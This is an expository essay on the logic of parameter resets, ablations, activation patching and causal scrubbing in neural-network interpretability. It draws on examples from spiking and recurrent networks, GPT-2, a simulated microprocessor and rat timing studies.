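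One remedy is to continue past the starting values:

p′ = p + k · (s − p)

where p is the learned value, s is the starting value and k = 1 is an ordinary reset. With k = 5, time constants that started at 12, 18, 44 and 76 milliseconds and ended at 10, 20, 40 and 80 become 20, 10, 60 and 60. If performance survives this too, the network is probably insensitive to the time constants in that direction. For larger k it is better to work with logarithms, which keep the values positive. Large values of k can also take the network outside the range where its responses are regular. Ahmad and colleagues went up to four times the full swap, but their straight lines held only as far as the swap itself.

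A parameter that training never changed can still matter a great deal, as the starting frequencies did in Choi and Chung's networks. A reset cannot test whether it matters, because the parameter is already at its starting value.

### Accuracy can hide a change

A reset changes accuracy only if it turns right answers into wrong ones or the reverse. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) compared several measures on 100 networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had five layers of 512 units and a final layer, and average accuracy was 96.8%. They reset one layer at a time.

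| Layer reset | Change in accuracy (points) | Increase in loss | Answers unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 | 1.23 | 57.4 |
| 2 | −6.3 | 0.29 | 91.7 |
| 3 | −1.9 | 0.30 | 96.2 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 0.32 | 96.8 |
| 5 | −1.7 | 0.36 | 96.3 |
| Final | −7.0 | 0.52 | 91.0 |

The loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct digit), so it also reflects the network's confidence. Resetting layer 5 lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points but raised the loss by 0.36. Since e^−0.36 is 0.70, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct digit fell by about 30%. The reset also changed 3.7% of the answers, more than twice the net loss of accuracy. The two measures rank the layers differently, because resetting layer 2 lowered accuracy more than resetting layer 5 did but raised the loss less.

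Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that when a network keeps its accuracy after a reset or re-randomisation, it also approximately keeps its function. Across all such changes to the digit networks, the rank correlation between the change in accuracy and the share of unchanged answers was 0.997. But this correlation was almost bound to be this high, because the share of unchanged answers and the new accuracy can differ only on the 3.2% of examples that the intact network got wrong. The change in accuracy correlated less strongly with a measure that compares the full output probabilities, at −0.87 (negative because it measures distance).

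Accuracy and the share of unchanged answers can differ more in GPT-2, which predicted the next word or word fragment correctly only 39% of the time. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 after re-randomisation. Preserved accuracy is therefore a reasonable first sign of preserved function, but a report that calls a reset harmless should also give the loss and the share of changed answers, which are both available from the same test run.

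### Different weights, same function

Sometimes a reset leaves the function exactly unchanged even though it moves parameters that the network uses. This can happen with ReLU units, the kind that set negative numbers to 0. For an incoming weight w, an outgoing weight a and any positive b,

a · max(0, w · x) = (a / b) · max(0, b · w · x)

With weights of w = 1 and a = 4, an input of 3 gives an output of 12. Weights of 2 and 2 give the same output, as do 100 and 0.04, and all three pairs give 0 for negative inputs. Mason-Williams and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that rescaling can make several common measures of the size of a layer's weights arbitrarily large or small without changing what the network computes.

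Suppose a unit starts with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 4, which already suit the task. Weight decay can move both weights to 2, because this reduces the sum of their squares from 17 to 8 while keeping their product at 4. Resetting both weights to their initial values doesn't change the unit's output for any input, but resetting only the incoming weight halves it. The harmless joint reset shows that the initial pair works as well as the trained pair, but it doesn't show that either weight is idle.

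A gain and an outgoing weight can trade off in the same way, so resetting both could hide the network's reliance on the gain. (Changes that a fixed readout cannot detect are different, since they have no effect even when nothing else moves.)

### Rare and unfamiliar inputs

A slow unit might matter only for recordings with a long pause. If these make up 1% of the test set and the network gets all of them wrong after a reset, accuracy falls by at most 1 point. If the test set contains none, accuracy does not change.

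The backup heads in GPT-2, for example, seem to do little on the sentences about Mary and John, but Rushing and Nanda note that on more varied text they sometimes copy names even in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda also found that heads make large direct contributions on only a small share of words, so they measured each head's self-repair on the 2% of words where its direct contribution was greatest.

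For time constants, a researcher could select recordings with long pauses or slow changes, or those on which the unit is most active. The selection should use only the inputs and the intact network, because choosing the examples whose outputs changed most after the reset would guarantee an apparent effect. Tests with noisier or faster recordings are also useful, because a parameter may help only under conditions that ordinary examples don't include.

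### What a harmless reset can support

A harmless reset supports an upper bound on the drop. Suppose a researcher resets all the time constants in one layer of five trained networks, and accuracy falls by 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.0 and 0.2 points. The average drop is 0.08 points with a standard error of 0.086. Assuming roughly normal variation between networks, the one-sided 95% upper bound is

0.08 + 2.13 · 0.086 = 0.26 points

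where 2.13 is the value from Student's t distribution for five networks. The researcher can then report that resetting these time constants together, which moved them by a stated typical distance, probably lowers average accuracy on this kind of test data by no more than 0.26 points. The bound doesn't cover larger changes, other scores, different inputs or a reset that includes another layer. Whether 0.26 points is small enough to ignore depends on the application, and the researcher should choose that limit before running the test.

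If a reset changes none of a single network's answers to n independently drawn test inputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of changed answers is about 3/n. With 1,000 unchanged answers, the reset could still change up to about 0.3% of answers to new inputs of the same kind.

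## From a drop in accuracy to a claim about mechanism

When a reset or shuffle does lower the score, it is tempting to conclude that the network uses the parameter for what its name suggests, such as keeping time or detecting a rhythm. The reasoning usually runs like this:

1. A researcher changed the time constants and left the rest of the trained network alone.
2. Accuracy on the same test recordings fell.
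3. The network's output therefore depends on the values of the time constants.
4. The time constants therefore do what their name suggests, and the units keep time for the task.

Statement 3 follows from the first two, apart from statistical uncertainty. Statement 4 does not follow, because a wrong time constant can lower accuracy even if the network never used the unit to keep time.

Some spiking networks, for example, update a unit's state as h(t) = β · h(t − 1) + input, where a larger β means a longer time constant. With a constant input of 1, the state settles at 1/(1 − β). Suppose training ends with β = 0.9, so the unit supplies a steady 10 to the next layer, whose weights have adapted to that value. Resetting β to 0.95 doubles the value to 20, and accuracy may collapse, even though the unit only supplied a constant that a bias could have supplied just as well.

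The leaky unit from the first section avoids this problem because it multiplies its input by α, so it settles at the same level whatever its time constant. But the time constant still affects the size of its fluctuations. If the input varies independently from step to step, raising the time constant from 40 to 640 milliseconds makes the fluctuations a quarter as large, which can disturb the next layer even if the task doesn't depend on timing.

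The evidence on preferred frequencies has the same gap. Choi and Chung's frequency sweep confirmed that their parameter sets which frequencies a neuron responds to, but not that the network uses those frequencies to recognise words.

### What counts as a clean intervention

James Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the interventionist account of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if a "surgical" change to X, one that can affect Y only through X, would change Y. Giving patients a drug may not be surgical. If the act of treatment has a placebo effect, patients who take the drug recover more often even if the drug itself does nothing.

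Woodward gives four conditions for a clean intervention, and they translate readily to parameter controls.

| Condition | How a reset or shuffle meets it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention alone sets the parameter | The researcher overwrites the value after training has stopped | The network recalculates the value as it runs |
| It has no other route to the score | Only the chosen values change | Loading the old checkpoint also restores old thresholds |
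| Nothing that affects the score in another way also decides when it happens | Every test recording passes through both versions of the network | The researcher resets the values only for difficult recordings |
| Other causes of the score stay the same | The weights and test recordings are identical | Training resumes after the change |

A carefully programmed control meets all four conditions, which few experiments on brains can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also defines a causal effect as the difference between the values of Y under two settings of X, in given circumstances. The drop in accuracy is such a difference, with the trained weights and the test data as the circumstances, so it is a causal effect of the parameter values.

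These conditions exclude routes that bypass the parameter, but they allow any route from the parameter to the score. Let x be the change in a time constant, m the resulting change in the unit's activity level and y the change in accuracy:

m = a · x

y = b · x + c · m

The total effect on accuracy is (b + a · c) · x. If a = 2, all the harm comes from the activity level when b = 0 and c = −5, and none of it does when b = −10 and c = 0. In both cases accuracy falls by 10 points for each unit of x, so changing the time constant alone cannot separate the two explanations. Changing it while holding the activity level fixed can, because accuracy then stays the same in the first case and still falls by 10 points per unit in the second. The encyclopedia uses equations of this form to show that two causal structures can fit the same observations but imply different results when the middle variable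 is changed.

Whether an intervention is clean therefore depends on which variable the claim is about. A reset is a clean intervention on the time constant. As an intervention on timekeeping, it resembles the drug trial, because it also changes the activity level, which can affect accuracy by itself. Woodward (2011) argues in *Mechanisms revisited* that we can understand mechanisms through information about what makes a difference to what, organised in space and time. On that view, a single drop in accuracy supplies one piece of the information needed to understand a mechanism.

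### Lesions in a machine that engineers understand

It is hard to check whether lesions lead researchers to the correct function in a trained network, because nobody knows that function in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors. Engineers know what each part of it does.

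They removed one transistor at a time and recorded whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others kept all three games from starting. Removing any of the remaining 385 kept one or two games from starting. Some of these transistors were necessary for just one game, which might suggest that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

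Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, which the three games happen to use differently. The result is also unlikely to generalise to other games. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game depends on, but the error was to name a transistor's function after the behaviour that failed. Calling a layer "the timing layer" because shuffling its time constants ruins a timing task could be the same kind of error.

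A correlation between activity and a variable can mislead in the same way. Some transistors switched at rates strongly related to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording plotted had a direct role in setting brightness.

This result does not establish how often lesions mislead researchers about trained networks. Engineers designed the processor's parts for reuse in any program, while training can produce units that specialise in one task. Jonas and Kording also used a crude score, which recorded only whether a game started. They suggest that lesions would reveal more if the processor repeatedly performed a single arithmetic operation. That is difficult to arrange in an animal but easy in an artificial network, where a researcher can, for example, present pairs of identical tones and vary only the gap between them.

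### Evidence that narrows the gap

A claim about function is easier to test if it predicts which errors a change will cause, not just that errors will increase.

Suppose a network's slow units carry information across a delay, and a researcher halves their time constants from 640 to 320 milliseconds. A unit then keeps 73% of its state after 100 milliseconds instead of 86%, and 4% after one second instead of 21%. The stored signal is 14% weaker after the short delay and 79% weaker after the long one, so errors should increase mainly on long delays. But long delays are usually harder anyway, and any damage might affect them most. A larger increase in errors on long delays is convincing evidence of this mechanism only if matched noise in some other parameter, such as the thresholds, does not produce the same pattern.

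A graded response, in which larger changes do more harm, is weak evidence on its own because random noise usually produces one too. The evidence is stronger if the claim predicts the shape of the curve, or if changes in opposite directions produce opposite errors.

#### Slowing and speeding up a rat's sense of time

Research on how rats judge time shows how much opposite errors can add to the evidence from a drop in accuracy. In *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015) recorded from the striatum, a region deep in the brain, while rats classified intervals as long or short. The pattern of activity there advanced faster when the rats judged an interval to be longer. Silencing neurons there with a drug made the rats worse at telling durations apart. The drug experiment showed that the judgments depend on the striatum, but the speed of the activity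 was only correlated with them.

In *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision* (2023), researchers at the same institute changed the speed directly by cooling or warming the striatum. Their institute, the Champalimaud Foundation (2023), reports that cooling stretched the pattern of activity in time and warming compressed it, without otherwise changing it. The rats had learned to report whether the gap between two tones was shorter or longer than 1.5 seconds. Cooling made them answer "short" more often, and warming "long". According to an abstract for a talk at the ENS in Paris, the errors were graded and the timing of the rats' movements did not change.

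General damage does not easily explain this result. If an internal clock runs 10% slow, it registers a gap of 1.6 seconds as 1.44, and the rat wrongly answers "short". If it runs 10% fast, it registers a gap of 1.4 seconds as 1.54, and the rat wrongly answers "long". Damage would make the answers less reliable, but there is no obvious reason for it to bias them in opposite directions under cooling and warming.

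The equivalent for a network is to multiply its time constants by a common factor. In Yamaguti and Nakamura's rhythm-switching networks, a neuron's state changes at each step by its leak rate times a quantity that depends on the network's current state. If every leak rate falls by 10%, the network passes through nearly the same states at 90% of the speed, so a rhythm of 40 cycles per second slows to about 36. Raising the leak rates by 10% gives about 44. But any network with these equations would pass this test, whatever it had learned. The test would confirm that time constants set the overall speed, but not that different neurons need different ones.

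#### Restoring one property at a time

Biologists often check a lesion by restoring what they removed. In frozen evaluation, copying all the learned values back always restores the score, because it recreates the original network. This is a useful check for programming errors but provides no evidence about mechanism.

A rescue is informative if it restores one property and leaves another wrong. In the example with the constant input, halving the unit's outgoing weights after the reset returns the supply to 10 but leaves the time constant wrong. If accuracy recovers fully, the harm came from the changed level of activity, not from lost timing. Restoring the time constants of only some units can also be informative if the researcher predicted beforehand which units matter.

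### Fast neurons, slow neurons and what replaces their activity

In their 20 networks, Yamaguti and Nakamura tested the prediction that fast rhythms depend on neurons with short time constants. They ranked each network's neurons by time constant and silenced them in steps of 10%, starting from the fastest, starting from the slowest, or in random order. They then measured how much of each rhythm's power remained in the network's output.

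Their main method was freezing, which holds a neuron's output at its average for the current rhythm. The table gives the median share of power that remained.

| Rhythm (cycles per second) | Fastest 10% frozen | Slowest 10% frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Theta (4–7) | Lost or strongly reduced | Lost or strongly reduced |
| Alpha (8–13) | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Beta (14–29) | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Gamma (30–50) | 0.00 | 0.96 |

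The contrast grows with the speed of the rhythm, as one would expect if fast rhythms need fast neurons. Even with the slowest 40% of neurons frozen, half of the gamma power remained. Freezing any tenth of the neurons, even a random tenth, eliminated or nearly eliminated theta, so theta cannot show which neurons' time constants matter. Yamaguti and Nakamura reasonably take this result as a sign that many neurons produce theta together.

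#### Average output or no output

The researchers also tried silencing neurons by setting their output to 0. Beta and gamma then weakened considerably even when they silenced the slow neurons, and the weakening did not increase steadily with the number of neurons silenced.

Suppose a slow neuron's output swings between 0.4 and 0.6. Freezing it at 0.5 removes the swing. Setting it to 0 also removes the constant 0.5, so the neurons it connects to receive a different average input.

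Average activity matters because it affects how strongly neurons respond to one another. A neuron in these networks outputs r = tanh(state), and the slope of this function is 1 − r², so a small change in the neuron's state has only 75% as much effect at an output of 0.5 as at 0. Yamaguti and Nakamura examined one network in which largely the same neurons produced beta and gamma. The average slope was 0.79 during beta and 0.86 during gamma. When they gradually moved the slopes from their beta values to their gamma values in a linear approximation of the network, with the weights and time constants fixed, the dominant frequency moved from the beta band into the gamma band.

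Freezing the slow neurons' output shows that beta and gamma rhythms depend little on those neurons' oscillation, as long as the neurons' average activity is right. Setting the output to 0 shows that the rhythms do depend on the slow neurons in some way. A researcher who used only the zero method might have concluded that slow neurons generate fast rhythms.

Frozen neurons still provide information about which rhythm the network should produce, because each neuron is frozen at a different average for each rhythm. Holding them at their average over all four rhythms would remove that information as well.

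Two further details limit what the figures show about the fast neurons. The silencing began at the start of each interval, before the network had settled into the new rhythm, so the fast neurons may be necessary for starting the rhythm, for keeping it going, or for both. Freezing them half a second later would help separate these roles. Second, a retained power of 0.00 describes the network's average output, not the individual neurons. In 13 of the 20 intact networks, neurons continued to oscillate at the alpha rhythm while the network produced beta, but their oscillations cancelled out in the average.

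#### An experiment on activity, not on time constants

The researchers changed the neurons' activity but not their time constants. A direct test would swap the time constants of the fastest and slowest tenths of the neurons while keeping all the neurons active. If gamma disappeared after the swap but remained under matched noise, the case that it depends on the time constants themselves would be much stronger.

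The results for slow rhythms show why a parameter's name does not reliably indicate its role. When Yamaguti and Nakamura started the time constants at 200 milliseconds, or spread them out, the networks retained more slow neurons, and the correlation between time constant and amplitude during theta strengthened from −0.15 to about −0.48. This negative correlation means that the slow neurons oscillated less strongly than the fast ones, even in the slowest rhythm. It therefore does not support their conclusion that the networks recruit slow neurons for slow rhythms when such neurons are available.

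The connections also produced slow activity without slow neurons, as in the networks of Abulikemu and colleagues. With the usual 50-millisecond start, the longest neuron time constant in a network had a median of 72 milliseconds, while the slowest-fading pattern of activity had a median time constant of 211 milliseconds.

### Changing activity instead of parameters

Freezing is one of several kinds of experiment that keep every parameter at its trained value and change the activity. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one input and replaces the output of one component with its output on another input. For example, one could run the network on a recording with a long gap between two tones, but replace one unit's activity with its activity from a recording with a short gap. If the network then answers "short", the unit's activity carries information about the gap that the network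 can use.

Causal scrubbing tests a more complete hypothesis. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes it as a way to evaluate claims about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it. The researcher replaces activity throughout the model with activity from other inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. If a unit is supposed to represent only the length of the gap, its activity can come from any recording with the same gap, whatever the pitch or the speaker. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should perform as well as before after all these replacements.

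The usual measure is the percentage of loss recovered. It is 100% if the altered model does as well as the original and 0% if it does as badly as the original with its answers shuffled among the examples. If the loss is 0.2 for the original, 2.2 with shuffled answers and 0.6 after scrubbing, the hypothesis recovers 80%.

| Method | What the researcher replaces | What stays the same | Hypothesis it can test |
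|---|---|---|---|
| Reset or shuffle | Parameter values, for every input | Inputs and all other parameters | The score depends on these values, or on which unit has them |
| Freezing | Units' activity, with its average | All parameters | The task needs this activity to vary |
| Activation patching | A component's activity, with its activity on another input | All parameters and all earlier activity | The component carries what distinguishes the two inputs |
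| Causal scrubbing | Activity throughout the network, from inputs treated as equivalent | All parameters and the information the hypothesis calls important | The network needs only the stated information |

Activity-based methods can therefore test what a unit represents, which a reset or shuffle cannot. But they cannot show whether the unit needs its learned time constant, since another value might have led to equally useful activity. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes claims that a component supports a behaviour from claims that a high-level model describes the network. A drop in accuracy after a reset supports a claim of the first kind. "These units measure the gap, and later units compare it with a stored duration" is a small high-level model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the formal theory of when such a model faithfully simplifies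 a network.

Combining the two approaches can show where the damage occurs. After resetting the time constants in two layers, a researcher could copy the first layer's original activity back into the network for each recording. If most of the accuracy returned, most of the damage would have passed through the first layer.

#### The replacement value again

An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* argues for using activity from randomly chosen inputs instead of zeros or averages when testing whether a component matters. It gives three reasons:

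- Zeros and averages may be values that the component never produces.
- They can shift the model's answers in an arbitrary direction. If a model's guesses are usually too high and the replacement happens to lower them, removing a component appears to help.
- They remove variation that can be harmful when it is wrong. Suppose a model trained with dropout normally uses module M2 but switches to M3 when M2 is silent. Zeroing M2 does no harm, so M2 appears unimportant. Giving it activity from the wrong input misleads the model, and performance falls.

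Freezing in the rhythm networks replaces activity with an average, so the same concerns apply. One could instead substitute a neuron's activity from another moment of the same rhythm. This would preserve its average and its oscillation but disrupt its timing relative to the other neurons.

#### Interactions that single changes miss

Changing one component at a time leaves gaps with either approach. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate the size of these gaps for an idealised model with straight-line connections, assuming that the output is a polynomial of degree 3 or less in the activity of the components. With two components, patching one at a time cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of this class of polynomials, and with five it cannot detect 71%.

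The same count applies to changing time constants one at a time. Let u and v be the changes in two of them. A polynomial of degree 3 in u and v has ten terms, and three of these (uv, u²v and uv²) are 0 whenever u or v is 0. Such terms represent, among other things, the kind of redundancy that hid the tone detectors' gains in the previous section.

Combinations of parameters are easier to test than combinations of activations. Patching an early component also changes the activity of later ones, so the researcher only partly controls which combinations the experiment covers. Resetting one time constant in frozen evaluation leaves the others unchanged, so the researcher can test any combination of resets.

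Undetected interactions may still be small. Kadu and colleagues examined one connection between attention heads in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of that effect's typical size.

Even if we correctly identify where a network stores information, we may not know where to intervene. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a study by Hase and colleagues, who found that the layers where patching located a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit.

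### "Causal" and "interventional"

Authors can overstate a result by making a causal claim about the wrong variable. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) study grokking in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones. They measure spectral entropy, which is how evenly the network's internal activity spreads over its possible directions, and find that it falls before the network improves on new examples.

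To test whether the fall in entropy matters, they mixed 10% of another example's activity into each example during training. This kept the entropy high and delayed the improvement by about 5,000 steps, from about 14,400 to 19,400. When they also kept the overall size of the weights the same as in normal training, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, so a change in weight size does not explain the delay.

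Truong and colleagues called this evidence causal in earlier versions of the paper. They now call it "interventional" because the mixing may have side effects they did not rule out, such as changes to the gradients or to the training algorithm's internal averages. The mixing could also make the task harder to learn, whatever happens to the entropy, because each example is combined with another that usually has a different answer.

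The change of wording is incomplete, because one proposition is still titled "Causal role of entropy collapse" and includes the claim that the collapse is the "primary causal driver" of generalisation. The paper's comparison also shows that a collapse is not enough for generalisation. In a simpler type of network, the entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, well below the level that preceded improvement elsewhere, but accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

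Under the interventionist account, the effect of the mixing can be called causal because the researchers controlled the mixing directly. They have weaker grounds for calling the effect of entropy causal, because they could change entropy only through the mixing. The same distinction applies to parameter controls. A careful experiment fully supports the causal claim that resetting the time constants lowered accuracy. It gives less support to the claim that accuracy fell because the network could no longer keep time, since the researcher did not directly set the network's ability to keep time.
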